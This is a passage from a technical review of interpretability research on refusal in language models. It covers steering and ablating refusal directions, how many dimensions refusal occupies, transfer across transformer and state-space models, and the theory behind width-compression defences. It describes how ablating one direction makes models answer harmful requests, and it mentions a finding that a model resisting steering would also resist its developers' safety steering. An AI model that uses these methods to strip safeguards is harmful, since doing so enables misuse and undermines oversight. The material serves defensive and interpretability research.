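This is weak evidence for a scaling law. The curve has three adjustable constants and describes three models, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. Nearly all the decline also comes between 7B and 13B, where width grows by 25%, and the effect hardly changes between 13B and 70B, even though width grows by 60%. Still, the order matches the ablation results for Llama 2, where the 7B model was also the easiest to attack and the other two were nearly equal without a system prompt.

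Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models do more computation after the point of steering, and that this weakens the effect of the added vector. A simpler possibility is that a vector long enough to change a 7B model may be too short for a 70B model, if the larger model's hidden states are longer. Ali and colleagues list trying longer vectors as future work. Ablation does not depend on the vector's length, so length cannot explain the decline that Arditi and colleagues found in Llama 2.

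Steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it in all three models. Ali and colleagues think safety training has already moved the models close to maximum refusal, so steering can reduce refusal more than it can increase it.

These results may not carry over to ordinary conversation, because choosing between two replies is much easier than writing one. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which vectors obtained from multiple-choice questions changed refusal on those questions but not in longer responses. Ali and colleagues say they do not know whether their method could fully bypass refusal.

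### Recovery from steering in a 70B model

Another reason to expect larger models to be harder to steer is that they may detect when something has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split hidden states into a large number of directions, many with a recognisable meaning.

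In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still active, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

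McKenzie and colleagues also investigated what causes the recovery. When they gave the unsteered 70B model an answer that already began off topic, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, more often than under steering. This suggests that the off-topic text itself is probably the main trigger for corrections. It is harder to explain from the text alone why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under the same steering, the text the model wrote after correcting itself improved on the baseline 2.1 times as much as a continuation from an on-topic opening of the same length. Setting 26 autoencoder directions associated with self-correction to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

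These results do not show that large models resist attacks on refusal. More than 96% of the steered responses did not recover by the experiment's measure, although this measure would miss a model that returned to the subject without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength for each direction until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. This makes the models' recovery rates comparable, but it removes any difference in how hard the models were to disrupt. They also say they cannot separate the effect of scale from the effects of architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B is three times the size of Gemma 2 9B, yet both had recovery rates below 1%.

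The kind of steering also matters. An answer about body positions plainly does not fit a question about probability, and the model could notice that mismatch. A harmful answer to a harmful question is on topic, so the same mismatch does not arise. None of the steering directions in the experiment targeted refusal, but Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama 3 70B, an earlier model of the same size, and it stopped refusing.

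McKenzie and colleagues raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8% by telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. They point out that a model that resists steering more strongly would also resist the steering its developers use to make it safer.

### Can other directions weaken refusal?

Experiments that ablate r̂ need a control that ablates a different direction. If disturbing a model along almost any direction weakened refusal, we would learn little about r̂ by ablating it, and protecting it alone would do little to preserve refusal.

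Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction of the same size at right angles to it. Removing the random direction had a far smaller effect on how often the model answered harmful requests, so most of ablation's effect does not come from disturbing the model in general. Even a small average effect from random directions could matter to a defender, though, because an attacker with the weights can try many directions and keep the most effective one.

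Brugere and colleagues tested a direction that is neither random nor the usual difference in means. They calculated

w = Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much hidden states vary along each direction and how those variations go together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The result is the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts under standard assumptions.

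The directions w and r can differ. Suppose, for example, that the difference in means is (2, 1), and the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the coordinates. Then w = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), which leans towards the second coordinate, while r leans towards the first. The cosine of the angle between w and r is 0.8, so ablating w reduces the distance between the two means by 40%, while ablating r reduces it to zero.

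In the undefended Llama 3.2 1B, w separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.997 for r. But ablating w raised the harm score from 0.08 to only 0.40, while ablating r raised it to 0.54. Brugere and colleagues argue that w mostly tracks what the prompts are about, because it already separates them at the first layer, before the model has done any processing related to refusal.

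This weakens Teo and colleagues' inference from linear separability to vulnerability. A wider model could separate the prompts more cleanly without being easier to steer.

It also makes defence harder. Removing w still raised harm fivefold, even though w was not the refusal direction and may have had little to do with refusal. This may be partly because w always overlaps somewhat with r, as in the example. A defence that disrupts only the usual estimate of r̂ could leave nearby directions open to attack, and refusal may occupy more than one dimension. Anyone who tests such a defence should also try other directions, as Brugere and colleagues did with their own.

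Changes unrelated to a refusal direction can also weaken a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data did so.

### Refusal directions in models without attention

The models discussed so far are all transformers, but some newer models move information between tokens without attention. Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. RWKV-6 uses a different kind of recurrence, and Zamba2 7B combines attention with state-space layers. Bosco and Srinivasan found a direction that controls refusal in each of these models, as well as in transformers.

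Bosco and Srinivasan also asked whether the refusal direction is the same in different models. Two models' hidden states have unrelated coordinates, so the vectors cannot be compared directly. The researchers therefore ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a map from one set of hidden states to the other. They used the map to convert the first model's refusal direction into the second model's coordinates, then removed the converted direction from the second model. In all six transfers shown in their main comparison, this made the second model answer about as many harmful requests as removing its own refusal direction did. Removing a random direction sent through the same map did not have this effect.

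A flexible map might have produced the second model's refusal direction even if the two models were not really similar. A pure rotation controls for this because it can turn the space but cannot stretch or reshape it. A harm probe transferred by rotation still reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.33 when the rotation was fitted on mismatched prompts. Removing a transferred direction had a weaker effect in RWKV-6 and at the attention layers of Zamba2, so the similarity is not equally strong everywhere.

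These results are relevant to both of Teo and colleagues' claims. On width, probes detected harm in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. The smallest model has a width of only 768, well below the 2,000 dimensions at which Teo and colleagues saw emotion probes improve, but its hidden states evidently contain a good deal of linear information about harm.

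As a defence, the random-projection model compresses queries and keys. Falcon-Mamba has a residual stream, like a transformer, but no attention heads and therefore no queries or keys. It still has a refusal direction, so such directions do not depend on queries and keys in general. Compressing queries and keys might still disrupt the direction in a transformer, where attention helps to build it.

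Bosco and Srinivasan report a result that seems to conflict with the original experiment by Arditi and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a direction estimated from the attention layers' new output could strengthen refusal, but one estimated from the accumulated residual stream made the models' text break down. Arditi and colleagues took all their directions from the residual stream, and theirs worked in 13 models. They chose the best of many candidates, which may explain the difference. If so, a failed attack on a defended model is weak evidence that the refusal direction is gone, because the attacker may have estimated it in the wrong place.

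## Geometry: how many dimensions does refusal occupy?

Removing one direction stops most refusals in many chat models, yet several studies conclude that refusal has more than one dimension. These findings are compatible because researchers can count either the directions that each stop refusals when removed alone or the directions that an attacker has to remove together. Many directions of the first kind give the attacker more options, while having to remove many together makes refusal harder to disable without damaging the model's other abilities.

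As a toy example, let u and v be perpendicular directions. Suppose the hidden state of every harmful prompt has a component of 3 along each, and the model refuses when the two components add up to more than 4. Ablating u leaves a total of 3, so the model complies. Ablating v has the same effect, and ablating any direction between them leaves a smaller total. A search would find infinitely many refusal directions, although the decision depends on a single number, the sum.

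Now suppose half of the harmful prompts have a component of 4 along u only, the other half have 4 along v only, and the model refuses when either component exceeds 1. Ablating u stops refusals only for the first half. Ablating the direction midway between u and v leaves each prompt with a component of 2 along its original direction, so the model still refuses all of them. To stop all the refusals, the attacker has to remove both dimensions.

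### Directions added by safety training

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training moves a model's hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. The average harmfulness of the model's replies to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pan and colleagues then compared hidden states at the first token of the reply before and after training, and fitted a matrix W and an offset that predicted the new hidden states from the old ones. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. A singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. They define the effective rank as the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of the change.

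With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimization, the rank was still rising at the last layer. The largest direction predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse.

The smaller directions responded more to features of the jailbreaks, such as hypothetical framing or role-play, than to harm. Removing one of them at layer 14 made the model answer one type of jailbreak again but still refuse the others. Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, except those that correlated strongly with harmfulness. Refusals fell, which suggests that the smaller directions feed into the dominant one.

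The model had received ordinary safety training before the experiment, so these directions are what the extra training against jailbreaks added. Refusal as a whole may use others. The training set also mixed several jailbreak methods, and a more uniform set might have produced fewer directions. Pan and colleagues predict that the effective rank will increase with both model size and data complexity.

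### Cones of refusal directions

The difference in means gives one direction per layer and token position, so it can't show how many other directions would work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, starting from a random vector and adjusting it towards three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should barely change the answers to harmless requests.

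They extended the search from single vectors to cones. Given N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, the cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, a cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions and ablating them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and in Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

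Wollschläger and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 1.5B parameters (hidden states 1,536 wide) to 14B (5,120 wide). Higher-dimensional cones contained more ineffective directions at every size, but effectiveness fell faster in the smaller models. They suggest that wider hidden states have room for more perpendicular refusal directions.

This is some of the most direct evidence that refusal has a different geometry in wider models, but the comparison has the same confounds as the earlier ones. The 1.5B model also doesn't obviously lack room, since a five-dimensional cone uses only 5 of its 1,536 dimensions. Bigger cones don't mean that the attack works better either, since ablating the usual direction was not clearly more effective on the larger Llama 2 and Qwen models.

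A cone can exist even if refusal depends on one number, as in the toy model that adds its two components. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for signs of separate mechanisms. When they ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. So they set a condition stricter than perpendicularity. Two directions are "representationally independent" if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the hidden state unchanged at every layer.

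Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was generally less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together stopped more refusals than removing one, which is hard to explain if refusal in this model depends on a single number. However, they trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced by ablating the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

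### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests that are harmless but incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used differences in means to compute a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

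Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect. In Gemma, refusal of harmful prompts rose to between 92% and 100%, and refusal of harmless ones to between 93% and 100%. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it was not human, while directions from safety categories produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

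The steering was so strong that the model refused nearly everything, which would hide most differences between directions. When Joad and colleagues tried weaker steering, the directions from non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests did not fit the pattern in the other models, raising refusal of harmful prompts only from 50% to 65% in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

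Ablation separated the categories much more clearly. Joad and colleagues pooled the prompts that the model had refused across categories, removed each direction in turn, and counted how many of those prompts the model now answered. They also estimated one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
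| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture is still a single direction, so these results do not mean that an attacker has to remove 11 directions. A short calculation suggests why the mixture does so much better. Suppose the 11 directions are unit vectors and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each of them, so they all share a component along it. Ablating one category's direction removes half of this component from the other ten, while ablating the average removes all of it and leaves parts that point in different directions for different categories.

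Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders. They found a small core of features active in every kind of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few categories.

Other studies find differences between kinds of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusing because the model doesn't know with refusing because the request is unsafe. Adding the direction for either kind generally increased refusals, though the size of the increase varied a lot between model families. In a matched pair of prompts, the knowledge direction led to more explanations about missing knowledge, and the safety direction led to more explanations about safety. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, but directions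 taken from those refusals do little to suppress refusal in general contexts.

Over-refusal also seems to span more dimensions. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on tasks it sometimes wrongly refused, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous subject. Ablating the usual direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on wrong refusals. The average direction for wrong refusals had a cosine of only 0.41 with the usual one at layer 17, and it varied by task. Wrong refusals also needed more principal components than refusals of harmful requests to explain 80% of their variance.

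The number of dimensions depends partly on which refusals a study includes. For plainly harmful requests, which matter most for misuse, one direction accounts for most of the effect. The others mostly concern the reason for refusing, the style of the reply or the form of the request.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to contradict all of this. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no linear subspace that encodes safety alone, in either the weights or the hidden states.

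Most of their experiments concern weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change that lay in this subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this restriction should preserve much more of the effect of the harmful training than of the mathematics training.

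In Llama 2 7B, for example, they kept half of the possible directions:

| Part of the weight change kept | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.74 | 20% |
| Random directions | 2.15 | 25% |
| Leading safety-training directions | 2.61 | 26% |
| All | 3.41 | 30% |

The leading directions preserved more of the effects on both harmfulness and mathematics than random directions did, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along them. But the gap was wider for harmfulness, where the leading directions carried 52% of the total rise against 25% for random ones, than for mathematics, where the figures were 60% and 50%. In this model, then, the subspace has some connection to safety but is far from exclusive to it.

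Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the subspaces that held most of the hidden states' squared length. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the mathematics problems.

This test could easily miss a refusal direction, for the same reason that a plot on two principal components can. Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with steering, which shows that some directions strongly affect refusal in a particular model at particular layers. They dispute the further assumption that such directions form a stable subspace that contains only safety and survives more training. Their conclusion that safety "is not linearly separable" is worded more strongly than this. If it meant that no flat boundary could divide harmful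 from harmless prompts, it would conflict with the probe results.

The finding still matters for defences that reduce dimension, because if refusal shares its directions with useful abilities, a designer can't simply discard the dimensions an attacker would use.

### Stable rank

The effective rank depends on an arbitrary cutoff, such as 90% or 95% of the variance. Stable rank avoids this. For a matrix M, it is

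sr(M) = ‖M‖² / σ₁²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries (the squared Frobenius norm) and σ₁ is the largest singular value. If each row of M describes one prompt, σ₁² is the largest part of that sum that any single direction can account for. Ablating one direction can therefore remove at most 1/sr(M) of the rows' total squared length.

In a toy example, matrices A and B each represent four harmful prompts in a two-dimensional space. Each row is one prompt's hidden state minus the average hidden state for harmless prompts. Matrix A has the rows (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Matrix B has the rows (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 4).

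| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared entries | 68 | 64 |
| Largest squared singular value | 64 | 32 |
| Stable rank | 1.06 | 2 |
| Difference in means | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Squared length removed by ablating it | 94% | 50% |

Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 2, because neither set of rows fits on one line through the origin. But the rows of A lie close to such a line, so ablating that one direction removes almost everything that distinguishes these prompts from harmless ones. In B, ablating any single direction removes no more than half of that difference.

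Stable rank reflects the size of components, not their effect on behavior. A model's refusals might depend on a small component that adds little to the sum of squares.

### Why refusals share a direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses stable rank to study why refusal is so concentrated. The experiments were run on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI with a hidden width of 2,048. Labunets subtracted the average harmless hidden state from the hidden state of each harmful prompt, as in the example above, and called the results refusal residuals. On seven datasets of 60 prompts each, the residuals had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, which means one direction could account for between about a third and nearly all of their squared length.

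Labunets traces this partly to the way refusals begin. Many of the example refusals in training data open with the same word, such as "I" in "I'm sorry". Let w_k be the vector that the model's last matrix holds for token k, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives to k as the first token of its reply. If the example refusal opens with token r, the loss on that token is −log p_r, and reducing it pushes the last layer's hidden state in the direction

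w_r − Σ p_k w_k

The push is towards the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the probability the model gave each word. If every refusal opens with "I", that first vector is the same for every prompt, so the pushes will all point in similar directions unless the average differs greatly between prompts.

Labunets proves an exact result about the training targets. Write the opening tokens as a matrix E with one row per example and one column per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the column of that example's opening token and 0 elsewhere. Then

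sr(E) = 1 / f_max

where f_max is the share of examples that use the most common opening. The proof is short. Each row has only one 1, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are the numbers of times each token occurs. They add up to the number of examples, and the largest is the count for the most common opening.

For ten refusals:

- If all ten open with "I", the stable rank is 1.
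- If eight open with "I", one with "Sorry" and one with "No", it is 1/0.8 = 1.25.
- If five open with "I" and the other five all open differently, it is 2, even though there are six openings.
- If five openings occur twice each, it is 5.

Adding rare alternatives hardly helps while one opening dominates.

The lemma covers only the targets, but the change in a hidden state also depends on the model's predictions and on every layer in between. Labunets therefore took one small training step at a time and recorded how the hidden states moved. Steps towards a refusal moved them along the refusal direction, and steps towards a harmful answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way, most clearly at layer 7. These movements had about the same stable rank as the refusal residuals. However, at layer 7 the main direction of movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction,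 so the first word of a refusal explains only part of the geometry.

### Varying the openings

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in a few dimensions, varying the openings should spread it across more. Labunets first tested this without training the model, by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose openings came from a pool of 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings in every layer from 7 to 15. It was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the effect did not fade as the gradients propagated back to earlier layers.

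In another test, Labunets chose sets of harmful prompts whose reference refusals in the dataset had 1 to 16 different openings. The sets with more openings had refusal residuals with a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction worked less well on them. But the model was the same throughout, so the test doesn't measure the effect of varied training. The sets with more openings may also cover more varied subjects, which could explain the result.

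Fine-tuning provides a better test. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the model normally answered and trained copies of it to refuse them. Each copy learned 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings, spread almost evenly across the questions. The copies needed different amounts of training, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank of the residuals was higher, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer refusals.

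Labunets followed two of the copies throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 in the copy with 8 openings and 0.375 in the copy with 16, which is 22 and 15 lost refusals on 40 questions. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, although the trend across all five copies is in the same direction.

Another of Labunets's results suggests that stable rank is not the whole explanation. The Allen Institute released versions of OLMo from several stages of training. The refusal residuals had similar stable ranks after supervised fine-tuning and after the later stages, but ablation removed far fewer refusals from the version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

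### More dimensions for refusal, or fewer for the model

Labunets's remedy of varied openings makes refusal occupy more dimensions and, unlike Teo and colleagues' compression, doesn't change the space around it.

The width of OLMo's hidden states does not seem to explain why refusal is concentrated in a few directions. The residuals have a stable rank of 1 to 3 in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so halving the width would still leave hundreds of times more dimensions than the signal fills. Narrowing the space would not spread the signal across more directions, and it could make refusal easier to remove if compression discarded the smaller refusal directions and kept the dominant one.

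The evidence for spreading refusal is still limited. It comes from one small model and English prompts. The fine-tuning experiment started with a model that already refused harmful requests and taught it to refuse harmless chemistry questions. A larger model trained from the start on varied refusals could behave differently. Labunets says varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

Labunets tested only one attack, which removed a single direction estimated from the same prompts used in the test. That favors the attacker, so the resistance might be greater on new prompts. But an attacker could still defeat a signal spread over five or ten dimensions by removing all of them. Labunets did not test this, noting that it would work only if the directions carried over to other prompts and the model kept its abilities without them.

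## Theory: would fewer dimensions make steering harder?

Teo and colleagues support their defences with a theorem about linear classifiers. The theorem is correct, but it limits how well a classifier can fit random labels, and lowering that limit does not make a real distinction, such as harmful against harmless, any harder to find. Other theories connect dimension to vulnerability more directly, but they conflict. One predicts that attacks on hidden states get stronger with width, and another that packing features into fewer dimensions makes a model more fragile.

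### The argument from capacity

The argument has four steps:

- A steering attack amounts to learning a linear classifier for a concept and then using the classifier's direction.
- Linear classifiers can fit more labellings of the data when hidden states have more dimensions.
- Reducing the dimension therefore weakens linear classifiers, and a concept that lay along one direction in the wide space spreads over several in the narrow one.
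- An attacker then has more trouble finding an effective steering vector.

For the second step, Teo and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit noise. Take N hidden states x₁ to x_N and flip a fair coin for each to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the family that agrees best with these labels, and average its agreement over all possible coin flips:

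R = E_σ [ max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A family with only one function scores zero, because that function matches random labels as often as it misses them. The score is high for a rich family because, for almost any set of labels, it has a function that fits them.

The family here consists of linear functions f(x) = w · x whose weight vector w has length at most L. The best w for a given set of labels points along Σ σᵢxᵢ, so

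R = (L/N) × E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖

An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the squared length, the products σᵢσⱼ of different labels average to zero, which leaves only the sum of the squared lengths of the hidden states. That gives the bound

R ≤ L‖X‖ / N

where X has one hidden state per row and ‖X‖ is its Frobenius norm. Teo and colleagues take the bound from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, who note that in this case it coincides with an older result.

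The last step assumes that every coordinate is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Then ‖X‖² averages ND, ‖X‖ averages at most √(ND), and

R ≤ L√(D/N)

With L = 1 and 200 prompts, the bound is 4.5 at a width of 4,096 and 3.2 at 2,048. Halving the width lowers the bound by a factor of √2. Lowering it tenfold would require cutting the width from 4,096 to 41.

### From random labels to refusal

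Teo and colleagues acknowledge that their defences assume a linearly separable safety concept. The following objections to the theory itself are inferences from the mathematics, not published criticisms.

Linear compression cannot spread one direction over several. A linear map Φ sends the average of a set of points to the average of their images, so it turns the difference in means r into the single vector Φr. That vector may be shorter than r, or zero if the map discards r, but it never spans more than one direction. Spreading refusal over more dimensions takes a nonlinear step or further training, and the theorem covers neither. Both of Teo and colleagues' designs involve further training, and the bottleneck also applies a nonlinear function.

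The bound also concerns labels unrelated to the hidden states. In the background section's toy model of six prompts, a flat boundary can split the points in up to 52 of the 64 possible ways in three dimensions, but in at most 12 on a line. Projecting the prompts onto the line along r̂ still keeps the harmful and harmless ones perfectly separated, because that split is among the 12.

Statisticians normally use Rademacher complexity to bound overfitting, where a low value helps whoever is fitting the classifier. In the theorem that Awasthi and colleagues start from, the error rate on new examples is at most the rate of errors and near misses on the training examples, plus a term that grows with complexity, plus an allowance for chance. With lower complexity, an attacker can be more confident that a direction separating the training prompts will also separate new ones. The role of N leads to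 the same conclusion, because doubling the number of prompts lowers √(D/N) by exactly as much as halving the width does, and more prompts can hardly make a refusal direction harder to find.

The factor √D reflects the length of the hidden states, not the number of directions. When every coordinate has variance 1, a hidden state has a length of about √D, so the bound grows with D. If hidden states of the same length all lay on a single line, the bound L‖X‖/N would be unchanged, and the true complexity would still be about 80% of it.

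Teo and colleagues also mention the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a linear classifier can separate however they are labelled. In D dimensions it is D + 1, which is far above 200 prompts at widths of both 4,096 and 2,048. Halving the dimension does matter inside a single attention head of Llama 2, where the random-projection model goes from 128 dimensions to 64. A flat boundary can almost always fit random labels on 200 prompts before that compression and almost never afterwards. But harmful and harmless are not random labels, and the attacker takes averages in the residual stream, which keeps its full width.

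The attack subtracts one average from another rather than fitting a classifier. Suppose, as Teo and colleagues do, that coordinates are independent with variance 1. Suppose also that the true difference in means has length 10 and the attacker averages 100 prompts of each kind. By the same formula as for pure noise, the sampling error has a typical length of 9.1 at a width of 4,096 and 6.4 at 2,048. The estimate therefore has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true direction at the larger width and 0.84 at the smaller one. If the compression also halves the squared length of the true difference, as deleting a random half of the coordinates does on average, the cosine stays at about 0.74. Halving the width therefore doesn't make the attacker's estimate worse in either case.

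The Gaussian assumption is also a problem, because a cloud of independent coordinates with equal variance looks the same in every direction and so contains no refusal direction to attack. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which is why two or three principal components can reveal something about them. With unequal variances, the bound depends on total variance rather than the number of coordinates. If 100 directions held 90% of the variance, a designer could discard thousands of other dimensions holding half of the remaining variance and lower the bound by only about 2.5%.

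### What a distance-preserving map keeps

The random-projection model rests on a different piece of mathematics, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into m dimensions, with m of the order of (log n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The value of m does not depend on the original dimension. Teo and colleagues cite the lemma to explain why a compressed head should still work. They argue that if compression preserves distances, it also preserves the dot products between queries and keys, so the attention weights stay roughly the same.

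A map that preserves distances in general cannot easily lose the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Preserving distances to keep the model's abilities intact should therefore keep its refusal direction intact too.

The lemma as Teo and colleagues state it leaves out the constant, but a random map with Gaussian entries supplies one. The chance that such a map distorts a given squared distance by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−m(ε²/4 − ε³/6)). Adding up this chance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives a total below 1, so that a suitable map must exist, when

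m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 200 points, one for each of the 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts:

| Largest allowed error in squared distance | Dimensions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4,542 |
| 20% | 1,223 |
| 50% | 255 |

Even as the allowed error approaches 100%, the formula requires 128 dimensions, the full width of a Llama 2 head, so it gives no guarantee at 64. Each token has its own queries and keys, so the real number of points is larger than one per prompt, which raises the requirement further.

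A random Gaussian map to 64 dimensions can still preserve most of the gap between the two class averages. The guarantee has to hold for all 19,900 pairs, but the gap is the distance between just one pair. The map typically changes a given squared distance by about 18%, and so the distance itself by about 9%. The chance that it shrinks a given distance by more than half is below one in 100 million.

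Margins survive in much the same way. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary through the origin, and let x be a hidden state scaled to length 1. The prompt's margin is the size of w · x, and

w · x = (‖w + x‖² − ‖w − x‖²) / 4

The two squared lengths on the right always add up to 4. A map that preserves each of them to within a fraction ε therefore changes w · x by at most ε, and any prompt with a margin above ε stays on its side of the boundary. For 200 prompts and a random map to 2,048 dimensions, the width of Llama 2's bottleneck, there is at least a 99% chance that every prompt with a margin above 0.16 stays on its side. If the bottleneck removes the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, it probably learned to do so in training, since a random map of the same width would leave most of the separation in place.

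Random projection does weaken a linear classifier in one respect. Suppose hidden states vary equally in all directions and a projection keeps a random half of the space. The gap between the class averages shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, but the spread along each remaining direction stays the same. If the averages were 10 standard deviations apart, they end up about 7 apart, and the error rate of a boundary halfway between them rises from 3 in 10 million prompts to 2 in 10,000. If they were only 2 apart, the error rate rises from 16% to 24%. Compression could therefore make a weakly represented concept harder to detect, but harmfulness in a 7B chat model is strongly represented.

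### Theories in which width helps the attacker

Researchers have long suspected that high dimension contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier fail. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with weight vector w, an attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to ε. The effects of these changes add up, so the output can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w is a unit vector with D equal weights, that is ε√D, or 64ε at a width of 4,096 and about 45ε at 2,048.

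The result depends on how one measures the change. If the attacker can instead move the input by a total distance of ε, the same classifier's output moves by at most ε at any width. Awasthi and colleagues prove a corresponding result about learning. When the weights have limited Euclidean length, the extra complexity due to an attacker grows as √D if the attack is limited per coordinate, but does not grow with D if the total distance is limited. Adding a direction moves a hidden state by some total distance, so it resembles the case in which width makes no difference. The theorem also concerns an attacker who perturbs the inputs to someone else's classifier, whereas in Teo and colleagues' argument the classifier belongs to the attacker.

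Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, offers the most direct support for a link between hidden width and attacks on hidden states. Fort altered the vectors of the first few tokens just after the embedding layer, searching for changes that would force the model to continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that Fort could force about half the time was proportional to the number of tokens under attack. The ratio κ, the number of output tokens controlled per attacked token, should follow

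κ = D × p / (χ × log₂ V)

where p is the number of bits per coordinate, V is the vocabulary size and χ is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit. If χ is the same in every model, κ is proportional to width.

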